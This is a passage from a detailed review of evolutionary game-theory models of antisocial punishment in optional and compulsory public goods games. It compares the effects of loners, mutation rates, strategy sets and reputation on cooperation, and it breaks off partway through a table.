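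When r is high, a weak fine can stop defectors without stopping cooperators. With r = 4.5 and c = 1, a defector in a group of five saves only 0.1 by not contributing, so a single fine of 0.11 makes defecting worse than contributing. The same fine hardly matters to cooperators who are displacing loners. Two cooperators in a group with three punishing loners each earn 3.5 from the game and lose 0.33 in fines, which leaves them far ahead of a loner, who earns σ = 1. If r is below 2, weakening the fine instead makes cooperation rarer relative to antisocial punishment.

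The figure of 98% depends somewhat on how often such cases come up in the random draws. Given the ranges above, only about 8% of the sets have a fine smaller than the cost of contributing, and about 1% have a fine of 0.11 or less. The average fine is larger than the most a cooperator could earn from the public good. Different ranges would have produced more exceptions, but the original argument would still fail, because Rand and Nowak found much the same outcome at the moderate values in the worked examples (β = 1 and r = 3) as in the averages.

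### Without loners, and with more mutation

Rand and Nowak also ran the compulsory game, with its eight strategies and 10,000 random sets. Plain defectors and antisocial defectors each held the population 50% of the time, and every other strategy less than 0.1%. They then weakened the effect of payoffs on reproduction. At intermediate strengths, antisocial defectors were the most common strategy and punishing cooperators the second most common, but defection was always more common than cooperation.

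They count this as evidence that selection favours antisocial punishment even without loners. At full strength, however, neutral drift would also produce an even split between the two kinds of defector. The comparison is more informative about voluntary participation, which still raises cooperation from almost nothing to about a third, although the further gain from punishment disappears when everyone can punish.

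For higher mutation rates they simulated the optional game with 1,000 random sets at each rate.

| | Low-mutation limit | u = 0.001 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Players who punish cooperators | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| Players who punish nobody | 8% | 9% | 32% |
| Sets with cooperation below one half | over 98% | 95% | 93% |

Hauser and colleagues extended the comparison to still higher mutation rates. They prove that, in the limit where nearly every newcomer picks a strategy at random, cooperation in the optional game does well if the public good is productive enough compared with σ. This condition is the same with all 24 strategies as it is without punishment, and the effects of punishing defectors and punishing cooperators cancel out, as they do in the compulsory game. In their simulations with r = 3 and σ = 1, selection did not favour cooperation at any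 mutation rate when all 24 strategies were available.

### Is punishment a form of self-protection?

In the low-mutation limit, strategies that punish cooperators make up 40% of the population on average, those that punish defectors 41% and those that punish loners 37%. These figures overlap because a strategy can punish more than one action. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is a self-interested way to hold off potential invaders of any kind and has no special link with cooperation.

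If this is right, players should punish the type that threatens them, not just anyone who differs from them. The average shares of the 24 strategies provide a way to check this.

| Among | Share who punish cooperators | Share who punish defectors | Share who punish loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | about 0% | 89% | 29% |
| Defectors | 27% | about 0% | 93% |
| Loners | 85% | 31% | about 0% |

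Drift alone would put every off-diagonal figure near 50%. Instead, each type usually punishes its next invader and leaves the third type alone. Defectors, who are at little risk of invasion by cooperators, punish them less often than chance would predict. This pattern fits well with the idea that punishment protects each type from its invaders.

The claim that punishment is self-interested is harder to accept. Suppose a group contains two cooperators, two loners who punish them and one loner who doesn't punish. The cooperators end with 0 and the punishing loners with 0.4, but the other loner keeps 1, as a second-order free rider who leaves the punishing to others. In the low-mutation limit, groups with three strategies never form, so punishers never compete with such free riders while there is anyone to punish.

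When the mutation rate u rises to 0.01 in the simulations, the share of players who punish nobody goes from 8% to 32%. Random mutation cannot fully explain this increase, since only 3 of the 24 strategies never punish, and picking strategies at random would give them 12.5%. Selection must also be working against punishers when several types are present together. Hauser and colleagues likewise find that selection disfavours every kind of punishment in the optional game once mutation is frequent enough.

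Rand and Nowak doubt that the idea of a second-order free rider suits their model. Everyone would gain if all players stopped punishing, so they regard refraining from punishment as a kind of cooperation and punishing as a kind of defection. This fairly describes how punishment affects the population as a whole. But an individual who stops punishing while others continue still gains, so "protecting one's strategy" describes the result better than "protecting oneself".

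### Loners who go looking for cooperators

The table also shows that loners do almost four fifths of the punishing of cooperators in this model, although people usually associate antisocial punishment with defectors who resent contributors. Loners stay out of the common enterprise and then give up some of their own payoff to harm the people who took part. Rand and Nowak admit that this may seem strange, but answer that loners who punish cooperators do better in evolution than those who keep entirely to themselves.

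Under the payoff formula, a single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so no game takes place and she receives σ like everyone else. The loners in her group still fine her for being willing to contribute, and with β = 1 she ends with −3. These early fines matter because they fall on cooperators before there are enough of them to earn anything from working together.

Whether loners could plausibly punish contributors depends on what the game represents. In García and Traulsen's example of a group hunt, someone who stayed at home would not know who had contributed, so it is doubtful that she could single out contributors for punishment. In other settings, outsiders can see well enough who contributes. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) compares these loners to a public that does not defend democratic institutions itself and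 penalises those who do.

The evidence about people is mixed. Rand and Nowak's own online experiments agreed with the prediction about loners. But in Italy, Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, found that it was mostly low contributors who punished cooperators, and that loners mainly did not get involved.

The collapse of cooperation in the optional game thus depends on two kinds of punishment that the 2007 model did not allow. Loners can punish people who joined the game, and defectors who joined can punish loners. In 2012, Julian García and Arne Traulsen removed both kinds but still let every participant punish any other participant.

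## Does cooperation return if those who opt out can neither punish nor be punished?

Cooperation returns, as long as new strategies appear rarely. *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), García and Traulsen's reply to Rand and Nowak, keeps the optional game and still allows antisocial punishment. But loners can neither punish nor be punished, which leaves nine of the 24 strategies.

| | Punishes nobody | Punishes defectors | Punishes cooperators | Punishes both |
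|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | plain cooperator | punishing cooperator | antisocial cooperator | spiteful cooperator |
| Defects | plain defector | selfish punisher | antisocial defector | spiteful defector |
| Abstains | plain loner | – | – | – |

### Only cooperators can still defend themselves

With all 24 strategies, each type can use fines to hold off the type that would displace it, but with only these nine, defectors and loners can't.

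Suppose a group has four defectors, who each earn 0, and one loner, who earns 1. When the defectors could fine the loner, she ended with −3. Now that they can't, she keeps her 1, and loners spread. Antisocial defectors do no better than plain defectors, because they can fine only cooperators, who would not have displaced them anyway.

When two cooperators share a group with three loners, each cooperator earns 2. The loners can no longer cut this to −1 by punishing them, so cooperators spread in turn. If these cooperators punish, a defector in a group with four of them still ends up with −1.6. The population then stays cooperative until cooperators who don't punish replace the punishers by drift.

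In their 2025 paper on choosing strategies, García and Traulsen compare the sets of four, nine and 24 strategies while varying the population size N and the group size n. When payoffs strongly affect reproduction, the set of nine gives the same amount of cooperation as the original four, but cooperation collapses with all 24.

### Exempting loners in one direction only

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, provide a simple way to see how much each half of the exemption contributes. Players in their model compare themselves with a randomly chosen role model and copy her if she earns more. If the two earn the same, chance decides. In the low-mutation limit, a newcomer's prospects then depend only on who earns more:

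- A strategy with an advantage always takes over.
- A strategy that starts at a disadvantage never does.
- A strategy that earns the same as everyone else has a 1/N chance.
- A cooperator among loners has a chance of one half. She has nobody to play with at first, and she is as likely to disappear as to gain a partner.

With the original four strategies, the population consists of punishing cooperators (N + 2)/(N + 8) of the time, or 94% when N = 100. The table extends this calculation to the other strategy sets, using the earlier payoffs and leaving out strategies that punish others for taking the same action they do.

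| Rule for loners | Strategies | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot punish, and nobody can punish them | 9 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Can punish, but nobody can punish them | 12 | 65% | 1% | 34% |
| Cannot punish, but others can punish them | 17 | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| Can punish, and others can punish them | 24 | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Preventing loners from punishing and protecting them from punishment each help, but only both together restore the original result. If loners can punish, the population spends a third of its time with loners who punish cooperators. If others can punish loners, it spends half its time with defectors who punish loners. The percentages are for the extreme case where players never copy anyone who earns less. In the 2007 model, where selection was weaker, cooperators' share of the time was 86% instead of 96%.

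Later descriptions of the 2012 result each stress one part of the condition that loners can neither punish nor be punished. Hauser and colleagues write that cooperation survives if defectors can punish cooperators but loners cannot. García and Traulsen write in 2025 that cooperation collapses only if participants can punish loners.

Barring loners from punishing and protecting them from punishment also need different justifications. García and Traulsen's hunting example explains why someone who stayed at home doesn't punish contributors, but not why the hunters can't punish her, since they know she stayed at home. García and Traulsen accept that whether participants should be able to punish loners depends on the situation. Full exemption is most plausible when loners also move out of reach, and hard to defend in a village where everyone meets again the next day.

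An option to leave does not always help, even if nobody punishes cooperators. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* simulates competing groups in which players can opt out and contributors fine defectors. In small groups, the option to leave reduced cooperation regardless of σ, the payoff for opting out. In large groups it increased cooperation, but only within a limited range of σ.

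Other proposals still let loners take part in punishment. *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference solves the problem* (Ohdaira, 2026) describes a network model in which cooperators, defectors and loners can all punish, with a probability proportional to a difference in payoffs.

### When people often try strategies at random

Cooperation's return also depends on mutation being rare. Traulsen and colleagues introduced the term "exploration dynamics" because they thought rare mutation suited genes better than people. They point out that about 20% of players cooperate in compulsory public goods games without punishment, although defecting always yields a higher payoff. They therefore consider it reasonable to study mutation rates above 10%.

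At such rates, punishers never disappear. Suppose the possible strategies are plain cooperation, punishing cooperation and plain defection. If a share u of newcomers choose among them at random, at least u/3 of the population will be punishing cooperators. With u = 0.5, this is one sixth, so a defector in a group of five meets 0.67 punishers on average and loses 0.67 in fines, more than the 0.4 she saves by not contributing. Plain cooperators do best, because they are not fined and do not pay to punish.

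Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators prevailed at high mutation rates even in the compulsory game, where they had almost disappeared in the low-mutation limit. Adding the option to abstain made little difference at these high rates. But only cooperators could punish in this model, and mutation would introduce antisocial punishers just as steadily if the model allowed them.

### How punishment cancels out, or makes things worse

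Hauser and colleagues tested this by starting from the high-mutation limit, in which almost every newcomer picks a strategy at random. With M strategies, each makes up very nearly 1/M of the population. Selection changes these shares only slightly, and a strategy gains if it earns more than average in this even mixture. The measure of cooperation is therefore

Δ = (average payoff of the cooperative strategies) − (average payoff of all strategies).

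Selection favours cooperation if Δ is positive. The sign doesn't depend on how strongly payoffs affect reproduction.

In a large population playing the compulsory game without punishment, cooperators earn c(1 − r/n) less than defectors. Half the population cooperates, so Δ = −c(1 − r/n)/2, which is always negative when r is smaller than n. With the restricted set of three strategies,

Δ = (n − 1)(2β − γ)/18 − c(1 − r/n)/3.

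A large enough fine β makes Δ positive. When all eight strategies are available, the effects of punishment cancel out, as in the two-player game, and Δ returns to −c(1 − r/n)/2.

The table gives Δ for a very large population with n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.3, β = 1 and, in the optional game, σ = 1.

| Who can punish | Compulsory game | Optional game |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Only cooperators, and only defectors are targets | +0.24 | +0.19 |
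| Everyone, and everyone is a target | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Only participants, and only participants are targets | – | −0.42 |

The bottom row shows the game that restored cooperation in the low-mutation limit. When exploration is frequent, it is the worst of the four games for cooperators. Four of the nine strategies punish cooperators and four punish defectors. Anyone who takes part can therefore expect to lose about 1.8 to fines from her four partners and spend about 0.5 fining them, while a loner loses nothing.

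| | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 0.84 | −1.47 |
| Defectors | 1.16 | −1.15 |
| Loners | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fines no longer affect how cooperators do against defectors, because they reduce both payoffs equally, but they leave both far below the loners. The larger γ and β are, the worse cooperation does. Punishment accounts for about 0.26 of the 0.42 by which cooperators fall short of the average. The other 0.16 arises because random choice among nine strategies produces few loners, so groups are larger and each contributor gets back less of her own contribution.

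Preventing loners from punishing or being punished has opposite effects when mutation is rare and when it is frequent, because the mix of strategies in the population is so different. When mutation is rare, loners replace defectors and are then replaced by cooperators, who have nobody to punish as they spread. Frequent mutation keeps cooperators and defectors present together, so they constantly punish one another while loners go unpunished.

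### Between the two extremes

Hauser and colleagues call the high-mutation limit physically unrealistic, and they used simulations to test how far its results hold at other mutation rates. They ran populations of about 100 individuals for ten million generations at mutation rates from 0.01 upwards, and averaged each strategy's share over the second half of each run. With the nine strategies, selection disfavored cooperation once mutation was frequent enough.

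When they varied the strength of selection at a fairly high mutation rate, loners became less common under weak selection, but defectors always outnumbered cooperators. They simulated only one set of payoffs and left open how the mutation rate at which cooperation fails depends on r, σ and the fines. Their result therefore shows that the recovery of cooperation reported in 2012 has limits, but not how narrow those limits are.

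### How often do people explore?

Hauser and colleagues give evidence for both low and high mutation rates. People generally avoid strategies that do worse no matter what others do, which suggests a low rate. But studies of learning in economic games suggest that a substantial part of play is random.

Some of the 20% of players who contribute without punishment may do so because they want to help the group or expect others to contribute, which makes them weaker evidence of random exploration. A model that treats them as random explorers also has to assume that they would try antisocial punishment as readily as contributing.

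*Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* argues that a constant exploration rate is unrealistic and that outside shocks can set off periods of experimentation. If so, a population might stay near the low-mutation limit for long periods and lose some of its cooperation each time people begin to experiment.

### Which strategies can a player reach next?

All the models above assume that a newcomer is equally likely to adopt any of the other strategies. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) shows that this assumption matters even when mutation is very rare. In a contest between two strategies, how common each becomes depends as much on how often it appears as on its chance of taking over. A strategy with a tenth of its rival's chance of taking over will still be more common if it appears more than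 ten times as often.

After an example with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the second example uses the optional game with the original four strategies, but makes it harder for loners to start taking part. This might be hard in genetic evolution because social life requires several new traits at once, and in social learning because people avoid a risky venture. Under strong selection, a population of 100 will consist of loners more than half the time if mutations away from abstaining are over 53 times rarer than other mutations. In larger populations, these mutations must be even rarer for loners to prevail that often, because punishing cooperators take longer to drift away.

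García and Traulsen then return to all 24 strategies and let each mutation change only one trait: whether the player cooperates, defects or opts out, or whether she punishes one of those three types. Each strategy can then mutate into only five others instead of 23. When every mutation is equally likely, the three most common strategies are cooperators who punish, loners who punish cooperators, and defectors who punish loners, and the population spends over 60% of its time with one of them. When only one trait can change, loners who punish nobody replace defectors who punish loners in the top three.

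A likely reason is that punishers lose their easiest route into the population. A plain cooperator can no longer produce, in one step, a defector who punishes loners, because that requires two changes. The population must first pass through plain defection, when loners can invade it.

The same restriction, that a mutation can change only one trait, would also make it harder for loners to restore punishment and cooperation. With nine strategies and equally likely mutations, loners are replaced by cooperators who punish about as often as by cooperators who don't. If only one trait can change, a loner who starts to contribute must first become a cooperator who doesn't punish. Under strong selection, a defector who then appears is certain to take over, while a punishing cooperator has a 1 in 100 chance. The population would reach punishing cooperation about once in every hundred cycles instead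 of every other cycle. The result in *Leaving the loners alone* therefore depends on mutations that can change two traits at once, as well as on loners who can neither punish nor be punished.

Mutations can also be small. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Hajime Shimao and Mayuko Nakamaru represent contributions and the severity of punishment as numbers between 0 and 1. Offspring usually inherit these numbers unchanged, and a mutation typically shifts one of them by only about 0.01. Mutation therefore does not keep producing the severely antisocial punishers that Hauser and colleagues' result depends on.

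Another trait in the model sets how punishment varies with the target's contribution. Positive values mean that low contributors are punished most, and negative values would mean that high contributors are. Shimao and Nakamaru expect that antisocial punishment can destroy cooperation if this trait starts at zero or below and changes in large steps. If it starts at zero and changes in small steps, they say further simulations are needed to determine the outcome. Their simulations did not allow negative values, so they did not test whether small steps protect cooperation.

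### Who decides which strategies exist?

García and Traulsen (2025) propose that a model should include all strategies of the same complexity without favouring one kind of behaviour, specify what players can see and do in the situation it represents, and connect to established findings about real behaviour. They answer the objection that this approach brings in strategies nobody observes by arguing that even a rare strategy can let a population move into or out of cooperation, so the evolutionary dynamics should determine which strategies matter.

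The nine-strategy set does well on the second principle if loners really can neither punish nor be punished. It does less well on the first. If payoffs had no effect, cooperators and defectors would each make up 44% of the population and loners only 11%, because loners have no punishment decisions to make and so count as one strategy. This imbalance matters little in the low-mutation limit under strong selection, where cooperators reach 96%, but it matters much more under frequent exploration, because the list of strategies then largely determines how common each type is.

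Shimao and Nakamaru question the first principle. They think people may punish cooperators out of envy or malice and punish defectors out of anger at injustice. They argue that if the motives are so different, models should not treat the two acts as variants of one behaviour. García and Traulsen's principle concerns how complex a strategy is, but equally complex strategies need not be equally likely to occur to people.

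Hauser and colleagues' result depends heavily on how likely people are to try each kind of punishment. Their fines cancel out because random newcomers punish cooperators exactly as often as they punish defectors. Suppose that half of a large population cooperates, and that people's own choice to cooperate or defect doesn't affect whom they punish. In the compulsory game with the usual values, each of a player's four partners who punishes her reduces her payoff by 1, and defecting raises it by 0.4. Cooperators will then earn more than defectors if the share of people who punish defectors exceeds the share who punish cooperators by more than 10 percentage points. If 30% punish defectors and 15% punish cooperators, for example, a defector loses 1.2 in fines on average and a cooperator loses 0.6, a difference larger than the 0.4 gained by defecting.

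The full strategy set rules out such a difference at the high-mutation limit, and the restricted set assumes an extreme version of it. Neither explains why people would be more inclined to punish defectors than cooperators. In another 2012 paper, Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen looked for an explanation in reputation. In their model, players sometimes know in advance whom their partners punish.

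## Can a reputation for punishing restore cooperation?

A reputation for punishing can restore cooperation if people learn often enough whom others punish. In the models described so far, players choose whether to cooperate without knowing how their partners will react, so punishing a defector doesn't make a player's later partners more likely to cooperate with her. In *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) let players know in some games how their partners would react. Cooperation and prosocial punishment then evolved together, even from a population that had neither.

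### Four kinds of donor, four kinds of recipient

A coin toss makes one of two players the donor and the other the recipient. The donor may pay c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, and the recipient may then pay γ to fine the donor β. Prosocial punishers fine donors who refuse to help, antisocial punishers fine donors who help, spiteful punishers fine every donor, and non-punishers fine nobody.

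With probability λ, the donor knows which of these four types the recipient is, because she has met her before, watched her or heard gossip about her. Donors also come in four types.

| Donor | If she knows the recipient is a prosocial punisher | If she knows the recipient is of another type | If she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | helps | helps | helps |
| Opportunistic cooperator | helps | refuses | helps |
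| Opportunistic defector | helps | refuses | refuses |
| Unconditional defector | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Opportunists help only when they benefit from it. Donors can avoid a fine by helping only when the recipient is a prosocial punisher. Everyone is sometimes a donor and sometimes a recipient, so a strategy combines a donor type with a recipient type, which gives 16 strategies.

Hilbe and Traulsen mostly use b = 4, c = 1, γ = 1 and β = 3. With these values and λ = 0.3, a recipient's average payoff per game is as follows.

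| Donor she meets | Prosocial punisher | Non-punisher | Antisocial punisher | Spiteful punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic cooperator | 4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Opportunistic defector | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Unconditional defector | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Each kind equally often | 1.88 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 0.70 |

The second row shows how reputation deals with second-order free riders. Opportunistic cooperators always help a prosocial punisher, so she never has to punish them. A non-punisher therefore gains nothing by not punishing, and she loses the help of the 30% of donors who know they can safely refuse her.

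The bottom row shows that in an even mixture of donors, a prosocial punisher earns λb/2 more than an antisocial punisher. Hauser and colleagues argue that fines cancel out when people try strategies at random, and the two punishers do earn the same if λ is zero. But any information at all gives people a reason to punish defectors rather than cooperators. Donors still don't immediately do better by cooperating, because opportunistic defectors earn the most of any donors in an even mixture of recipients.

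### How much must donors know?

Suppose that everyone in a large population is an opportunistic defector who doesn't punish, so nobody helps and everyone earns 0. One player starts to punish donors who refuse to help her. With probability λ, a donor knows this and helps, which gives the punisher b. Otherwise the donor refuses, and the punisher pays γ to fine her. Punishing therefore pays if

λb > (1 − λ)γ, which means λ > γ/(γ + b).

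With b = 4 and γ = 1, the threshold for λ is 0.20. As a recipient, the punisher loses 0.5 per game at λ = 0.1 and gains 0.5 at λ = 0.3.

In a finite population, she also gets ahead by making others poorer. Each of the other players has her as one of N − 1 possible partners, and loses c by helping her or β by paying her fine. Prosocial punishment then has an advantage if

λb − (1 − λ)γ > −[λc + (1 − λ)β]/(N − 1),

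which rearranges to

λ > [(N − 1)γ − β]/[(N − 1)(γ + b) + c − β].

For N = 80, this is (79 − 3)/(395 + 1 − 3) = 76/393, or about 0.19. It is close to 0.20 because the punisher's fines and requests for help are spread over 79 people.

The cost of helping, c, and the fine, β, hardly affect the threshold, but β has to be large enough to deter defection. A defector who doesn't punish must do worse than a population of cooperators who do, which requires β > c + (b + γ)/(N − 1). Here, β must exceed about 1.06.

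### The way out of defection

When nobody knows anyone's reputation, a prosocial punisher among defectors loses γ each time she punishes and gains nothing, so her strategy disappears. An antisocial punisher among defectors has nobody to punish, so she gets the same payoff as a non-punisher, and the shares of the two types drift randomly. Under very strong selection and rare mutation, if λ is below the threshold, the population spends a quarter of its time in each of four states: opportunistic or unconditional defection, each with either antisocial punishment or no punishment. Antisocial punishers are therefore present half the time, although their strategy gives them no advantage.

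Hilbe and Traulsen suggest that antisocial punishment emerged in the 2010 and 2011 models because those models assumed anonymity. Their explanation fits the compulsory game, in which Rand and Nowak also found an even split between plain and antisocial defectors. It explains less about the optional game, where loners fined cooperators and so avoided being displaced by them. Hilbe and Traulsen's players cannot abstain, so their model does not include this use of antisocial punishment.

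Once λ is above the threshold, a population of antisocial defectors can reach cooperation in three steps.

1. Opportunistic defectors drift in. They earn the same as unconditional defectors, since there are no prosocial punishers for them to treat differently.
2. A prosocial punisher appears among the opportunists. At λ = 0.3, she gains 0.5 per game as a recipient, and her strategy takes over.
3. Every recipient now punishes refusal. An opportunistic defector who faces such recipients loses 2.4 per game on average, because she refuses and pays the fine whenever she doesn't know whom she has met. A cooperator loses only the 1 she spends on helping, so cooperators of both kinds spread.

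Returning to defection takes longer. Only unconditional cooperators who punish can replace opportunistic cooperators who punish, and only by drift. Non-punishers can then drift in, because unconditional cooperators help them too, and defectors quickly displace a population that helps everyone and punishes nobody. Under very strong selection with N = 80, the model's transition probabilities imply that unconditional defectors last for about 600 mutations before opportunists replace them, while opportunistic cooperators who punish last for about 3,600 before non-punishing cooperators take over. In the long run, when λ is just above the threshold, the population consists of opportunists who cooperate and punish for 55% of the time, and of unconditional cooperators who punish for 35%. It is in a non-cooperative state for the remaining 10%.

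Hilbe and Traulsen also use their result to question Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise any behaviour. They argue that people whose reputations are known will stop punishing those who help them, because they would lose help they value. This is a good argument about helping, but it doesn't obviously apply to a rule about, say, sexual purity, where a violation may bring the punisher no benefit.

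### Mistakes, retaliation and experiment

Gossip can be wrong, so Hilbe and Traulsen added a probability that a recipient's known reputation is false. With λ = 0.3, prosocial punishment remained the most common habit while fewer than about 10% of reputations were wrong. Around that rate, most donors helped regardless of reputation. Defectors took over when errors were much more frequent. Applied to a large population, the threshold argument implies that punishers no longer gain among opportunistic defectors once more than about 26% of reputations are wrong, because too few donors recognise them and some donors help non-punishers by mistake.

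Retaliation adds to the cost of punishing, so the model represents certain retaliation by raising that cost to the level of the fine (γ = β = 3). The threshold roughly doubled, to a little over 0.4, but cooperation and prosocial punishment still evolved above it. However, players in this calculation cannot choose whether to retaliate, and they cannot gain a reputation for doing so.

The threshold also holds when people explore often. Information had much the same effect in simulations with a mutation rate of 0.1 as in those with a rate of 0.0001, although frequent exploration changed how many donors were opportunists. By contrast, the exemption for loners restored cooperation only when mutation was rare.

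The model with sixteen strategies leaves out some that a donor might use, such as helping only antisocial punishers. If donors decide separately whether to help strangers and each of the four known types of recipient, there are 2⁵ × 4 = 128 strategies. Hilbe and Traulsen calculated the long-run shares for all 128 and found the same change at the threshold. Above it, almost all donors helped strangers and known prosocial punishers. Between 40% and 50% also helped recipients of other types, since those types had nearly disappeared and selection had little effect on how donors treated them.

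Cooperation did fall behind when payoffs had little effect on copying. All strategies are then about equally common, and only one of the four types of recipient gives donors a reason to help. García and Traulsen later warned that the list of strategies in a model can bias it. That applies here too, but the bias is against cooperation.

At the usual parameter values, spiteful punishers disappeared with or without information. A spiteful player can benefit from fining others only by making her competitors poorer, and she gains only if β > γ(N − 1). With γ = 1 and N = 80, the fine would have to exceed 79. Spite also needs high anonymity to enter a population of opportunists. Hilbe and Traulsen point out that many laboratory experiments have small groups, anonymous players and cheap punishment, and may therefore exaggerate how spiteful people are.

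### Why larger groups need more information

The same reasoning applies to a compulsory public goods game. Suppose each player, with probability λ, knows how all the others in her group punish, and otherwise knows nothing about it. An opportunist who knows this contributes only if prosocial punishers outnumber antisocial ones.

A single prosocial punisher joins n − 1 opportunistic defectors. Each of them contributes with probability λ, which gives her rc/n, and defects with probability 1 − λ, which costs her γ in punishment. Punishing pays in a large population if

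λrc/n > (1 − λ)γ, which means λ > nγ/(rc + nγ).

Hilbe and Traulsen simulated groups of five with r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.5 and β = 1.5. With these values, the threshold for λ is 5/11, or about 0.45. Defection dominated at λ = 0.3. At λ = 0.6, prosocial punishment became the most common habit and cooperation spread.

As group size increases, the threshold rises and the chance that a player knows everyone in the group falls. In the table, r, c and γ stay at these values, and a player knows each of her co-players with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

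| Group size n | λ needed | Chance of knowing all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

In this example, reputation can start cooperation in groups of up to six but not in groups of seven. Hilbe and Traulsen think such a limit may explain why large societies rely on central institutions to punish.

The limit depends on two assumptions that dos Santos and Wedekind (2015) don't make in *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*. They increase r with group size, so contributing remains about equally attractive. If r/n stays at 0.6 in the example above, Hilbe and Traulsen's formula gives a threshold of 0.45 for every group size. In the table, r stays at 3, so each contribution is worth less to the punisher in a larger group, and the threshold rises.

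Dos Santos and Wedekind's players also don't need to know everyone's reputation. A player may contribute whenever she recognises at least one punisher. If a group contains three punishers and she forgets each one's reputation with probability 0.1, she still recognises at least one 99.9% of the time. Contributing then saves her a fine of β and costs her c(1 − r/n), which is 0.4 here, so with β = 1.5 she gains 1.1. Recognising a contributor gives her no reason to contribute, because contributing still costs her 0.4 whatever the others do.

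This difference appeared in their simulations of 500 players, which began with defectors who never punished. A reputation for punishing often led to cooperation, including in larger groups and with more forgetting, whereas a reputation for contributing rarely did. Cooperation still declined as groups grew. When cooperation collapsed, it did so as Hilbe and Traulsen describe: unconditional cooperators replaced opportunists, stopped punishing and gave way to defectors.

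However, players in these simulations could punish only defectors. If some players punish contributors, an opportunist has to judge which kind of punisher is more numerous, so recognising one prosocial punisher is no longer enough. The simulations therefore show that a group can be larger than Hilbe and Traulsen's formula suggests, but only if antisocial punishment is already absent.

### What can people actually know about a punisher?

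Dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind explained punishment by reputation before Hilbe and Traulsen did. Their paper *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011) showed mathematically that punishing can benefit punishers in the long run if they later receive more help. Punishment also evolved in their simulations of up to 40 more complex strategies, including some that punished cooperators and some that responded to a reputation for generosity. An experiment, *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (2013), later found that people who punished in front of observers recovered their costs through the help they later received.

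Hilbe and Traulsen note that the mathematical part of the 2011 model leaves out antisocial punishment, and that the model's players can respond only to what a partner did last. Their model includes antisocial punishers and gives an exact threshold, but it assumes that donors know more. An informed donor knows a recipient's type, including how the recipient would react to situations she may never have faced.

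This matters most once cooperation is established. If every donor helps, no recipient has recently had a reason to punish, so a prosocial punisher's record looks the same as a non-punisher's. Yet the model assumes that 30% of donors can still tell them apart, and these donors keep second-order free riders out by refusing to help non-punishers. For them to see the difference, some donors would occasionally have to refuse help, through error or exploration, and give punishers a reason to punish.

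Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, object that information about reputations is free in both models. They study a more general game in which a challenger may attack a defender, who may fight back, lowering both players' payoffs. Refusing to help someone who may then punish the refusal is a special case. The challenger must give up some payoff to check the defender's reputation.

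If finding out whether a recipient punishes reduces a donor's payoff even slightly, no state with successful deterrence is evolutionarily stable. When all recipients punish, a donor gains nothing by checking any one of them. Donors who don't check help everyone, so recipients no longer need to be willing to punish, and this willingness can disappear through drift. If enough recipients lose it, donors again do better by refusing to help.

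Berger and De Silva found that deterrence can nevertheless last if a check reveals only the defender's last action and lowers payoffs much less than fighting does. Challengers who check make it worthwhile for defenders to fight back. Once most defenders do, challengers who never attack replace those who check, because they avoid the payoff loss from checking. Many slightly different mixtures of strategies are then possible. No single mixture is stable, but the population returns to one of them after a small disturbance. Simulations with 10,000 players gave similar results.

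More detailed information undermined cooperation. If a donor can find out how often a recipient punishes, the recipient can punish just often enough to deter refusals. In Hilbe and Traulsen's game, a donor saves c = 1 by refusing and risks a fine of β = 3, so punishing one refusal in three would be enough. When all recipients settle near this rate, they become so similar that donors gain nothing by checking and stop doing it. Recipients then stop punishing, and defection takes over. In one of Berger and De Silva's simulations, deterrence collapsed in this way when challengers could see 35 past actions.

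In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, recipients either always punish a given act or never do, so they can't cut back by punishing it only sometimes. More information therefore only helps cooperation. Their λ measures how often donors know a recipient's reputation, while Berger and De Silva vary how much information a reputation contains. Frequent but imprecise information would work best in both models. Berger and De Silva do not test antisocial punishment, because their defenders can react only to an attack.

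People must also be willing to pass information on. *The emergence and selection of reputation systems that drive cooperative behaviour* simulates populations in which this willingness can evolve or disappear. It argues that, in a population without cooperation, a reputation system based on punishment is likely to appear first and start cooperation.

### A reputation for contributing, when people can opt out

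None of these models includes loners, who did most of the punishing of cooperators in Rand and Nowak's optional game. *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) adds reputation to that game and keeps every form of punishment. Reputation in this model depends on whether someone contributes, not on whom she punishes.

The simulations had 1,000 players in groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 2. Each group played 11 rounds on average before it broke up. After every round, each player received a reputation that everyone knew: 1 if she had contributed, and 0 or −1 if she had defected or abstained, depending on the population's social norm.

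Players could base their choice on the average reputation of the others in their group. A cautious cooperator, for instance, contributes if the average is above 0 and otherwise abstains. There are 11 rules for making this choice, three of which ignore reputation. Each can be combined with any of eight punishment habits, which gives 88 strategies.

Podder and colleagues found that, without reputation, about 20% of actions were cooperative when nobody could punish, and about 12% when anyone could punish anyone. The four norms they compared changed these levels as follows.

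| Norm | Reputation of defectors | Reputation of loners | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with all forms of punishment |
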